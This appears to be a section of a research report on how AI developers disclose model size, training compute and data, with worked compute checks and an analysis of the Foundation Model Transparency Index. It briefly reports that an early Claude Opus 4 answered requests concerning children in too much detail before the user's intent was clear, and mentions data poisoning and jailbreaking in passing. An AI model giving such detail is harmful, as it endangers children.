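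AIAL, which grades these summaries, found that Google's summary for Gemma 4 differed only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and marked it down for giving general answers where the template asks for detail. Google does disclose the size of its open-weight Gemma models, and even includes it in their names, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. It would gain nothing by hiding the figure, since users have the model files.

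### Google's reasons, item by item

Google gave its fullest explanation in its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which is published by the Stanford centre CRFM and scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. For the 2025 edition, Google submitted its own report on Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The answers, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, are more useful than OpenAI's single sentence about GPT-4 because Google responded to each item separately.

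On compute, Google wrote that FLOP and parameter figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with facts about the architecture and data. It added that bad actors could do the same, and that reverse engineering might expose security weaknesses. Google said it endorses the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped to found, and did not claim that compute is hard to count.

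The point about combining figures is correct, as the square-root calculation for Gemini Ultra shows. But it is an argument for withholding some of the figures, and Google uses it to withhold all of them. Suppose Google had published only a compute total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model. Dividing by six gives active parameters × tokens, which would fit 100 billion active parameters with 83 trillion tokens as well as 400 billion with 21 trillion. Google gave a hint about the ratio of parameters to tokens for Ultra, but not in its account of how it trained Gemini 2.5, so a rival would have had to guess.

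The security reason is weaker. Google did not say what vulnerability a compute total would reveal, and it is hard to think of one. For example, someone trying to trick Gemini into giving dangerous instructions needs access to the model, and Google sells that access.

Google also justified withholding the total that includes experiments by arguing that compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do or how risky it is, because models are becoming more efficient. This argument has considerable merit. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments found an efficiency gain of about 44 times over six years. But if an agreement limits training compute, a verifier has to check that compute, however poorly it predicts risk.

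Google cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, and privacy attacks as reasons for withholding several items about training data. Poisoning is a reasonable objection to naming the five largest public datasets, since an attacker would know where to plant the text. It may also justify withholding the names of the firms that supply human-written data, because an attacker could try to target their staff. But Google gave the same reason for the index's item on whether any outside party had direct access to the data, and naming an auditor would not reveal what is in the dataset.

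Google wrote that it is not yet technically feasible to measure energy use precisely and consistently across different AI systems, and that no standard method exists. But in 2021 Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had published a paper on carbon emissions that gave the number of chips used to train T5, their measured speed and the training time. Google may be right that companies' figures would not be comparable, but it could have given its own and said how it got them.

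The only answer given for the dataset size, language mix and length of the training run was "We do not disclose this."

All of these were reasons for not telling the public. The table below covers whether each would also justify refusing to make a confidential declaration to a verifier.

| Information | Google's reason for withholding it | Would it justify refusing a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final run, parameters | Rivals and bad actors could combine the figures | No, if the verifier keeps them secret |
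| Compute including experiments | The same, and compute is a poor proxy for capability and risk | Only if the verifier wants it as a proxy; not if the rule itself limits compute |
| Main data sources | Data poisoning, privacy attacks | Mostly no, but the verifier would have to guard its files well |
| Cost | Would expose research investments and product plans | No, if the verifier keeps it secret |
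| Energy | No standard method of measurement | No; the verifier could set the method |
| Dataset size, languages, training time | None given | There is no reason to weigh |

Most of the objections apply only if the figures get out. Figures declared confidentially could still get out, since government systems can be broken into and officials leave for jobs with rivals. A company could therefore reasonably ask that the figures stay on a secure machine and that few people see them, but these objections are weaker grounds for withholding them from everyone outside the company.

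### Anthropic's steady silence

Anthropic does not appear to have published the size of any Claude model it has sold, so it does not fit the pattern of developers that once reported model size and then stopped. It was more open about its early research models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists four of them, the largest with 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens.

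The same table shows why it helps to have all three numbers. It lists 2.65 × 10^22 FLOP for the 52-billion-parameter model and 6.12 × 10^22 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model can't have used less compute. The rule gives 2.65 × 10^23 for the larger model, so the exponent in the table is almost certainly a typo. A reader with only the compute figure would have been wrong by a factor of ten, with no way to notice.

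A company that never disclosed is in one way harder for verifiers than one that stopped. Verifiers can calibrate their estimates on Google's older models of known size, although those models are ageing. They can't do the same for Claude because no Claude model has a known size, and Anthropic's research models are too old and too small to help much.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the passage on training data from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4. Anthropic said it trained the models on public internet data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. The company also said that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access password-protected pages.

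Anthropic was clearer than Google about the kinds of data it uses. The index gave a point to Anthropic for listing its methods of acquiring data, but not to Google, which said it used "most of these industry methods" and then gave examples. Google was clearer about hardware, since Anthropic would not say which chips had trained Claude 4, or how many. Neither company gave a parameter count, a compute total or a number of tokens.

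Anthropic mentions training in the card where it is relevant to a safety test. For instance, it reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered requests concerning children in too much detail before the user's intent was clear, and that the team responsible for later training improved this. This shows how the company responds to a bad result but gives no information about scale.

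Anthropic described nearly everything it withheld as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this reason, or a close variant, in answer to more than twenty of the index's questions, including those on compute, dataset size, chips and water. The index team compiled Anthropic's report itself, but some answers contain first-person objections to the scoring, so the company evidently contributed to them. In one, Anthropic argues that it deserved the point for basic model properties because it had disclosed most of them "apart from parameter and architecture".

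There is some logic to treating water use as a trade secret, because a rival could use it to estimate training compute. In the index's sample answers, which use invented numbers, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at 3.74 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, needs about 10,000 megawatt-hours. At 1.8 megalitres of water per 1,000 megawatt-hours, that comes to about 20 megalitres. A rival working backwards from 20 megalitres would get 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, within a fifth of the true figure. A real estimate would be less accurate because the conversion factors vary with the chip and the data centre. Still, a company determined to hide its compute must also hide its energy and water use, so people interested in the environmental impact lose those figures too.

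Although Anthropic puts great emphasis on safety, it did not claim that publishing these numbers would be dangerous. It raised a security risk only for its organisation chart, which might expose employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. A purely commercial reason is easier for a verifier to accommodate, because the company could share the numbers in confidence. Drug companies, for example, give regulators manufacturing details that the regulators keep secret. Anthropic's wording refers only to what it discloses "publicly", so it does not rule out a similar arrangement.

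By July 2026 Maynard had found EU training-data summaries from Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but his comparison and the follow-up search list none from Anthropic. He warns that a missing summary does not necessarily mean a company has broken the law, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Faisal reported that Anthropic published a loss curve for Claude later in 2026, after OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss. The curve adds to what outsiders know about Claude's training, but they cannot work out training compute from it or from OpenAI's record.

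### What a boast about Grok is worth

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said very little about the training of Grok 3 in 2025, and most of what it did say was in launch material. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave it 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. xAI did not submit a report, so the index team searched its public pages. On one data question after another, the entry in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* is "No information provided".

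The team found one claim about compute. In the Grok 3 announcement, xAI said it had trained the model on its Colossus cluster "with 10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". The scorers rightly gave no credit for this, because xAI didn't say which models it meant, and the developers of such models had mostly not published their compute. Grok 3 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the comparison is with PaLM, but 2.5 × 10^26 if it is with a model that used ten times as much compute as PaLM. Launch charts that show one model's compute as a multiple of another's have the same defect, as did OpenAI's chart in the GPT-4 report, which set GPT-4's compute to 1.

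xAI also advertised the size of the cluster, which was 200,000 chips by May 2025. If all of these were H100s running at two-fifths of their rated speed, they would perform about 6.8 × 10^24 operations a day, more than twice PaLM's entire training. This gives an idea of what xAI could do, but not of what it did. The company did not say how many of the chips had trained Grok 3 or for how long, and the count dates from after the model's release.

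Musk was more specific at an investment conference in November 2025, where he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. As head of the company he was in a position to know, but he was speaking to investors, who tend to be impressed by large numbers. He also did not say how many of the parameters were active, so his figures are little help in estimating compute.

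The PaLM 2 leak is probably better evidence than Musk's remark, even though Google never confirmed it. Employees presumably wrote the documents for colleagues who needed accurate numbers, rather than to sell anything. The leak also gave two numbers, which an outsider could check against Google's statement that the model was smaller than PaLM. However, readers could not see the documents.

A verifier could still get some use from a remark like Musk's by comparing it with what the company declares. A company has reason to overstate its numbers to investors and, if a law places extra duties on models above some level of compute, to understate them to a regulator. If xAI declared a model of 1 trillion parameters after its chief executive had said 3 trillion in public, the verifier would have reason to ask about the difference. If the two figures matched, the verifier would learn little, because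 both would rest on the company's word. Because nobody signs a remark or defines its terms, the speaker can also say later that he was rounding or meant a different model.

xAI's EU summary for Grok 4.5, published by July 2026, is a more formal statement. The company answered yes to all six questions about sources, so it says that it used public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, its own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. That is a big change from the blanks in the index a year earlier, and more than Google answered for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI did this without having signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. Maynard cautions that nobody has audited any of these summaries. On quantity, xAI chose the top band, more than 10 trillion text tokens, which also contains an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

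## Open-weight developers: weights published, training described less

Some developers publish their models' weights. Meta has released its Llama models for anyone to download, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba do the same with many of theirs. Outsiders can count the parameters of such a model, but they still depend on the developer's account of its training tokens, data sources and compute.

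### What the files show

A downloaded model consists mostly of its parameters, which are large tables of numbers, along with the settings needed to run it. A reader can work out a lot from these about DeepSeek-V3, for example, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

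Anyone with the files can check both parameter counts. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 contain 257 experts each. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so the experts hold 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion. Each token goes through nine experts in each of these layers (eight chosen for it and one that every token uses), so it uses 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion expert parameters. The rest of the network, about 14 billion parameters, processes every token. Adding it gives roughly 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active.

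The files don't show how long a model was trained, because its parameter count doesn't change during training. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates compute for a range of open models with the six-operations rule. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens and took an estimated 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Another of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens and took an estimated 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times as much, yet its file is about as large. These estimates were possible only because the developers had published their token counts.

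A developer can publish far more than weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model released with its training data, its recipe and a tool that lets anyone rerun a single training step and check that the result matches exactly. The paper also notes that open-weight developers vary considerably in how much they reveal about data and methods. Meta's disclosures have varied as much between Llama releases.

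### Llama, from seven named sources to none

Meta's first Llama paper gave more information about its training data than the GPT-3 paper did. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) listed seven sources and gave the share of training, number of passes and disk size for each. Common Crawl made up 67% and C4, another set of cleaned web pages, 15%. GitHub, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5% and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%.

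The books came from Project Gutenberg, which offers out-of-copyright works, and from Books3, part of a public dataset called The Pile. They supplied 4.5% of 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 63 billion, compared with the 48 billion that GPT-3 took from Books1 and Books2. Meta, unlike OpenAI, disclosed where its books came from, and it criticised other developers for relying on undocumented data, giving "Books – 2TB" as an example.

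*Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training dataset, went through Meta's description of the Llama 1 training data item by item and found nothing on how Meta had handled personal information or toxic text, and no threshold for one of the quality filters. A researcher could have used the description to build a similar dataset, but not an exact copy.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published five months after the first LLaMA paper, no longer listed its data sources. It described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that contained nothing from Meta's products, left out some sites full of personal information, and used the most factual sources more heavily. It did report the number of tokens (2 trillion) and the chip-hours for each of the four model sizes.

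*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the report on Llama 3.1, describes over several pages how Meta processed its training text. For example, Meta kept only the latest version of each web page and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used Llama 2 to label whether pages met its quality requirements, then trained smaller, faster classifiers on those labels. It also sorted documents into 176 languages. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

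These categories describe what the text was about, not where Meta got it. The quarter devoted to mathematics and reasoning, 3.9 trillion of the 15.6 trillion tokens, could have come from web pages, licensed textbooks or pirated ones. Even so, Meta disclosed more about Llama 3.1's training data than several rivals did about theirs. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how six open-weight models handle pieces of words, has an appendix on each model's training data. The researchers found proportions for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Falcon, but none for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 or Aya Expanse.

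Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI pointed out. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives the sizes of the models, and a model card gives token counts and chip-hours. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the card's description of the data: publicly available text, licensed data, and information from Meta's own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. The report's scorers found no named public dataset and no description of how Meta had processed the data.

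| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Sources of data | Processing of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23, calculated | Seven, with shares | Described for each source |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23, calculated | "Publicly available" | A few remarks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25, stated | Four subject categories only | Several pages |
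| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24, calculated | Broad kinds only | Almost nothing |

Meta's disclosure about data got much worse over these two years, despite a partial recovery in the middle. Its disclosure about scale declined less. The compute column has an entry for every model because Meta kept publishing token counts, which readers could use to calculate compute when Meta didn't state it.

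However, the calculated figure for Llama 4 Maverick leaves out the compute used to run a second model. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training at the time. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, so one forward pass takes 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion operations per token. Training Maverick itself takes 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion operations per token. If Behemoth processed every token that Maverick trained on, running Behemoth took more than five times as much compute as training Maverick.

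The 2.38 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Maverick can't include all this computation. If they did, each chip would have had to perform about 1,700 trillion operations per second, close to the H100's theoretical limit even in its fast 8-bit format. Meta explained that, for most of the data, it reused computation from Behemoth's own training. A verifier who counted only Maverick's training run would therefore miss most of the computation that went into the model. A rule based on compute has to specify how developers should count a teacher model's computation.

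### Copyright as a motive

Meta never explained why it stopped naming its data sources. The most obvious reason would be fear of copyright lawsuits, and some of the evidence for that comes from court records.

In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in a federal court in California. Their complaint relied on the Llama 1 paper, in which Meta had named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as training data. In its formal answer in January 2024, Meta admitted that it had used parts of Books3 to train both Llama 1 and Llama 2. Meta had described the Llama 2 data only as publicly available, although it included parts of a dataset that Meta had named in the Llama 1 paper five months earlier.

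Internal emails that became public in early 2025 are more direct evidence of motive. In one, a Meta product director discussed training on Library Genesis, the pirate library that OpenAI had also used, and listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on whether training on the books was fair use, mainly because the writers suing Meta had offered little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their work.

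These records show that Meta used pirated books and that at least one manager saw silence about them as legal protection. They do not show why the Llama 2 paper does not list the sources of its training data or why Llama 4 has no technical report. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have caused the Llama 2 omission, since the writers sued only eleven days before Meta released the model, when the paper must have been nearly finished. But Meta could have left out the sources because it feared a lawsuit. It had offered Llama 1 only to researchers but allowed commercial use of Llama 2, so it had more to lose if a court found that it had infringed copyright.

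What Meta withheld also suggests a legal motive more than a commercial one. In the Llama 3.1 report, Meta explained in detail how it filtered text, which is hard for rivals to work out, but left out the names of well-known datasets, which would have been most useful to a plaintiff. A company worried mainly about competitors would have hidden the filtering methods first. This is an inference from a single report, though, and Meta's silence about both methods and sources for Llama 4 is consistent with either motive, or with haste.

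A legal motive for secrecy would be harder for a verifier to accommodate than a commercial one, because a court might order the verifier to hand over files it had promised to keep confidential. But the legal risk comes from naming the data sources. Token counts and compute totals don't show whose books a company copied, so copyright is a poor reason to withhold them, and Meta kept publishing its token counts while the authors' case was in court.

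### How common the losses are

Developers of models other than Llama may have behaved differently. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models, with a cutoff of 29 August 2026. For 27 of the releases, the developer had published the weights but little of what it used to make them. For the other 14, it had also provided substantial access to training code and data. Islam and Zaman scored each release on the 24 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators that bear on pretraining.

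The average score was 8.9 out of 24, and no release scored more than 18. The open-weight group averaged 5.2, with Llama 1 and the first Falcon models highest at 10. The more open group averaged 16.1. Part of this gap comes from the grouping itself, because publishing code and data placed a release in the more open group and also earned it points.

In ten of the families, Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it, which gave 24 comparisons. The score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Releases lost credit 38 times for something their predecessor had disclosed, and gained credit 28 times for something it had not.

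A score could stay the same while the disclosures behind it changed. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from one of the most open model families, both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained points for disclosing its web crawler, the subject mix of its data and its hardware, but lost points for not disclosing its compute total, the provider of its computers and the models it was derived from.

DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for each of its first three releases in the sample to 5 for DeepSeek-V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. With V3, the company lost two points because it no longer described how and why it processed its data, but gained one for stating the number and type of chips. It lost the hardware point with V3.2, and with V4-Flash it lost the point for saying whether the model derives from an earlier one. All six releases got credit for disclosing the size of the dataset.

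Only two of the 41 releases, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, and none of the 27 open-weight ones did. Outsiders can still make at least a rough estimate of pretraining compute for most of the open-weight group, because 23 of the 27 met the criterion for data size and anyone can count their parameters. Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1, for example, but the release got no credit because Meta did not explain how it had arrived at the figure. Readers can reproduce it with the six-operations rule.

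Verifiers have far less information about training data. Only one of the 27 models, Llama 1, got credit for naming its main public datasets, and none got credit for disclosing the mix of subjects or kinds of website in its data.

These results do not clearly show a general decline. If each change in score had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would have turned up about one time in three. The count of losses also depends heavily on two comparisons, in which Llama 2 lost seven points that Llama 1 had earned and Falcon 2 lost six. The other 22 comparisons contain 25 losses and 25 gains. Islam and Zaman claim only that later releases do not consistently preserve earlier disclosure, which their evidence supports well.

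The method has other limits. The authors chose the sample themselves and, with two exceptions, included only releases that had a technical report. Llama 4 had none, so it is missing, although it might have been the worst case. On the other hand, they scored what was available in 2026, so newer releases could look worse because there had been less time to document them. They also gave no credit for a practice described in an earlier report unless the developer had stated that it still applied. Some apparent losses may therefore be details that a company did not repeat, and the authors say that a loss doesn't prove deliberate withholding.

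ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed each score, and both authors checked every decision against the sources. The second author worked from the existing records, which could have influenced the result, and the two did not calculate how often they agreed. At least one decision looks harsh. DeepSeek-V3 got no credit for the duration of its training, although Llama 1 got the point with much the same information. DeepSeek gave the chip-hours, the number of chips and a rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which comes to about 55 days.

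### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek-V3 may score only 5 out of 24, but DeepSeek published the numbers a verifier would want most. The first step is to calculate the pretraining compute:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, which is about 9.6 billion seconds. The second step is to divide:

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 340 trillion operations per second per chip

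Whether this is plausible depends on the chip and the number format. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in the 8-bit format but kept attention and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. Its chips would have run at about 35% of the 16-bit limit, or 17% of the 8-bit limit. Some shortfall is to be expected because DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication with other chips.

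The table below compares this with the same calculation for Meta's models. Meta stated the speed for Behemoth, and the others are calculated from the developers' figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours. For Llama 1, the calculation uses Meta's figure of 380 tokens per second per chip.

| Model | Chip | Trillion operations per second per chip | Share of the chip's 16-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
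| Llama 1 65B | A100 | 149 | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B | A100 | 136 | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | H100 | 227 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 262 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | H100 | 390 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 343 | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3 falls well within the range. Its true speed was probably a little higher than the table's figure, because the rule omits attention and an extra block that DeepSeek trained to predict one more token ahead. By a rough count, including them would raise the figure to about 400 trillion, close to what Meta reported for Behemoth, which was also trained in the 8-bit format.

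The check can catch only large misstatements. If DeepSeek had trained on four times its declared number of tokens in the same number of hours, each chip would have had to perform nearly 1,400 trillion operations per second, which is hard to believe. At one and a half times the declared number, the speed would have been about 510 trillion, which is impressive but possible. The check also can't resolve a smaller discrepancy between two Meta papers. The 2023 paper gives 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, and the 2024 report gives 1.8 trillion. The implied speeds are 136 and 122 trillion operations per second, and neither is unusual.

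The check has a more serious weakness, which is visible in the DeepSeek report itself. The company states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the declared total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek seems to have multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens rather than added up its records. If so, the token count cancels out, and the check tests only whether 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens is a sensible rate for a model with 37 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens and declared 14.8 trillion, the declared hours would have shrunk in proportion and the result would still be 340 trillion. To test the token count, a verifier would need a total from the cluster's logs or from someone other than DeepSeek.

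The chip-hours also cover only part of the work behind the model. DeepSeek says its total of 2.788 million hours, which includes the later stages of training, leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also used a model from its R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, much as Meta used Behemoth to teach Maverick. This teaching took place during post-training, for which DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours, and that figure can hardly include training the R1 model.

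If a developer withholds the number of tokens, readers can't carry out the first step. A reader who knew only DeepSeek's chip-hours could assume a speed of 200 to 400 trillion operations per second and estimate 1.9 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 9 to 17 trillion tokens. This kind of estimate is still useful, and it is all that readers can get for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but it requires them to assume the speed that the check was supposed to test.

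If the developer withholds the chip-hours instead, the first step still gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but outsiders have no chip-hours to divide it by. The developer could then report half or twice its real token count without any outsider noticing. If it withholds the token count as well, neither step is possible.

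## How far the transparency indexes show a decline

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is the main attempt to measure disclosure across the industry. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 result under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline".

The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. It covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. It is good evidence that the largest developers disclosed very little about size, compute and data, but much weaker evidence that they disclosed less than before, because most of the questions and many of the companies had changed since 2024.

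### How companies earn points

In 2025, 34 of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use after release. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, as for publishing its training compute.

In April 2025, the index team asked each of 23 developers for a report on its flagship model, and seven sent one. The team wrote reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members independently scored every indicator. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

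Companies could then reply to their draft scores, and many did so at length. The replies raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 points for AI21 Labs. A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into its reply.

The scoring rules also produce some odd results. To get the point for training compute, a company has to give a figure to at least one significant digit and explain how it measured the compute. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 missed a point under a similar rule because it had not described the tool it used to identify languages when it said that 80% of its training text was in English. However, it got the point for disclosing what it pays for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid it to disclose this.

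IBM got five points on questions about user data and newly written human data by saying that it had used neither. That is a valid answer, and some companies disclosed less. But this scoring means a company with a simple training process can earn points more easily than one with a complex process.

### Size, compute and data in 2025

The table below gives each company's total score and the number of indicators it met in the three groups most relevant to a verifier. Some of the 2023 and 2024 totals were calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report. Their paper gives two different 2025 totals for Anthropic and two for Meta, and the table uses the only ones that fit the published average of 40.69.

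| Company and 2025 model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Model information (of 4) | Compute (of 9) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | | 64 | 95 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | | 56 | 72 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
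| OpenAI, o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | | | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | | | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | | | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | | | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI met one each, by saying they had used their own computers.

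The average score on compute was 26%, up from 17% in 2023, but this is weak evidence that reporting improved, because IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 points awarded. The other eleven companies averaged 12%, and seven of their twelve points were for naming whoever ran the computers.

DeepSeek and Meta got no credit for a compute total, although outsiders can estimate theirs from parameter and token counts. Outsiders can't make that estimate for o3, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues add that developers say least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. If so, the gaps in disclosure are largest for the models that a limit on training compute would most likely cover.

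Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has no separate indicator for parameter count. Its indicator for basic model properties combines size with architecture, components, and input and output types, and a company must disclose all of them to get the point. The index lists six companies that met none of the four indicators on model information: OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney. These companies weren't publishing full descriptions of their models, but the scores can't show whether reporting of size in particular had changed since 2024.

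Companies did worst on the properties of their training data. Eight of the 13 met none of the five indicators, which cover the data's amount, languages and subjects, outside access to it, and whether others could reassemble it. The five that disclosed the amount were IBM, Writer, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, although OpenAI had published some of this information for GPT-4.

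### Where the 17 points went

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. Five developers from the 2024 edition, including its top scorer, were missing in 2025. They had averaged about 63 in 2024. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. This change in the companies covered would have lowered the average considerably even if no company had changed its behaviour.

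The table below recalculates the fall for different sets of companies.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that sent their own report in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The same seven without IBM | 54.7 | 47.3 | −7.3 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from changes in which companies were scored. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores in the second, and the median change was −6 points. But Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while the other seven gained 11 in total, mostly because of IBM and Writer.

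The 2024 average was also unusually high because the team had changed how it collected information. In 2023 it searched for public information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) instead used reports requested from companies, which could include facts they had never published. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them, close to the 2023 and 2025 averages.

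The number of developers that sent reports fell from 14 of the 19 approached in 2024 (74%) to seven of 23 in 2025 (30%). This comparison also exaggerates the decline, because in 2025 the team approached at least eight developers that it had not approached in 2024, including Apple and Nvidia, and none of those eight sent a report. Of the 14 named developers that it approached in both years, 11 sent reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. That is still a clear drop, and perhaps better evidence of declining openness than the scores, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the indicators.

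Companies score much higher when they write their own reports. In 2025, those that did averaged 54, and those that didn't averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because companies that refuse to write a report tend to be more secretive anyway. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the weights are available, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. But on 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

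Mistral, a French developer, is an example of how hard it is to separate these effects. Its score fell by 37 points, the largest drop, after it stopped sending its own report. It lost every point it had for data, compute and the other inputs to its model. Its flagship had also changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to the closed Medium 3. Some of the 37 points therefore reflect a real loss to the public, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how many. Anthropic also stopped sending a report but lost only five points. It had corresponded at length with the index team about its draft scores.

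The team also changed most of the indicators, keeping only nine from 2024 as they were, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones. Many became stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other rules became more lenient. Developers had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and could get credit for environmental figures they didn't have if they named the supplier that did.

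Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect of these changes. A company that disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024 could easily have gained or lost six points, the median fall. Islam and Zaman avoided this problem in their later audit of open-weight models by applying the same 24 criteria to every release.

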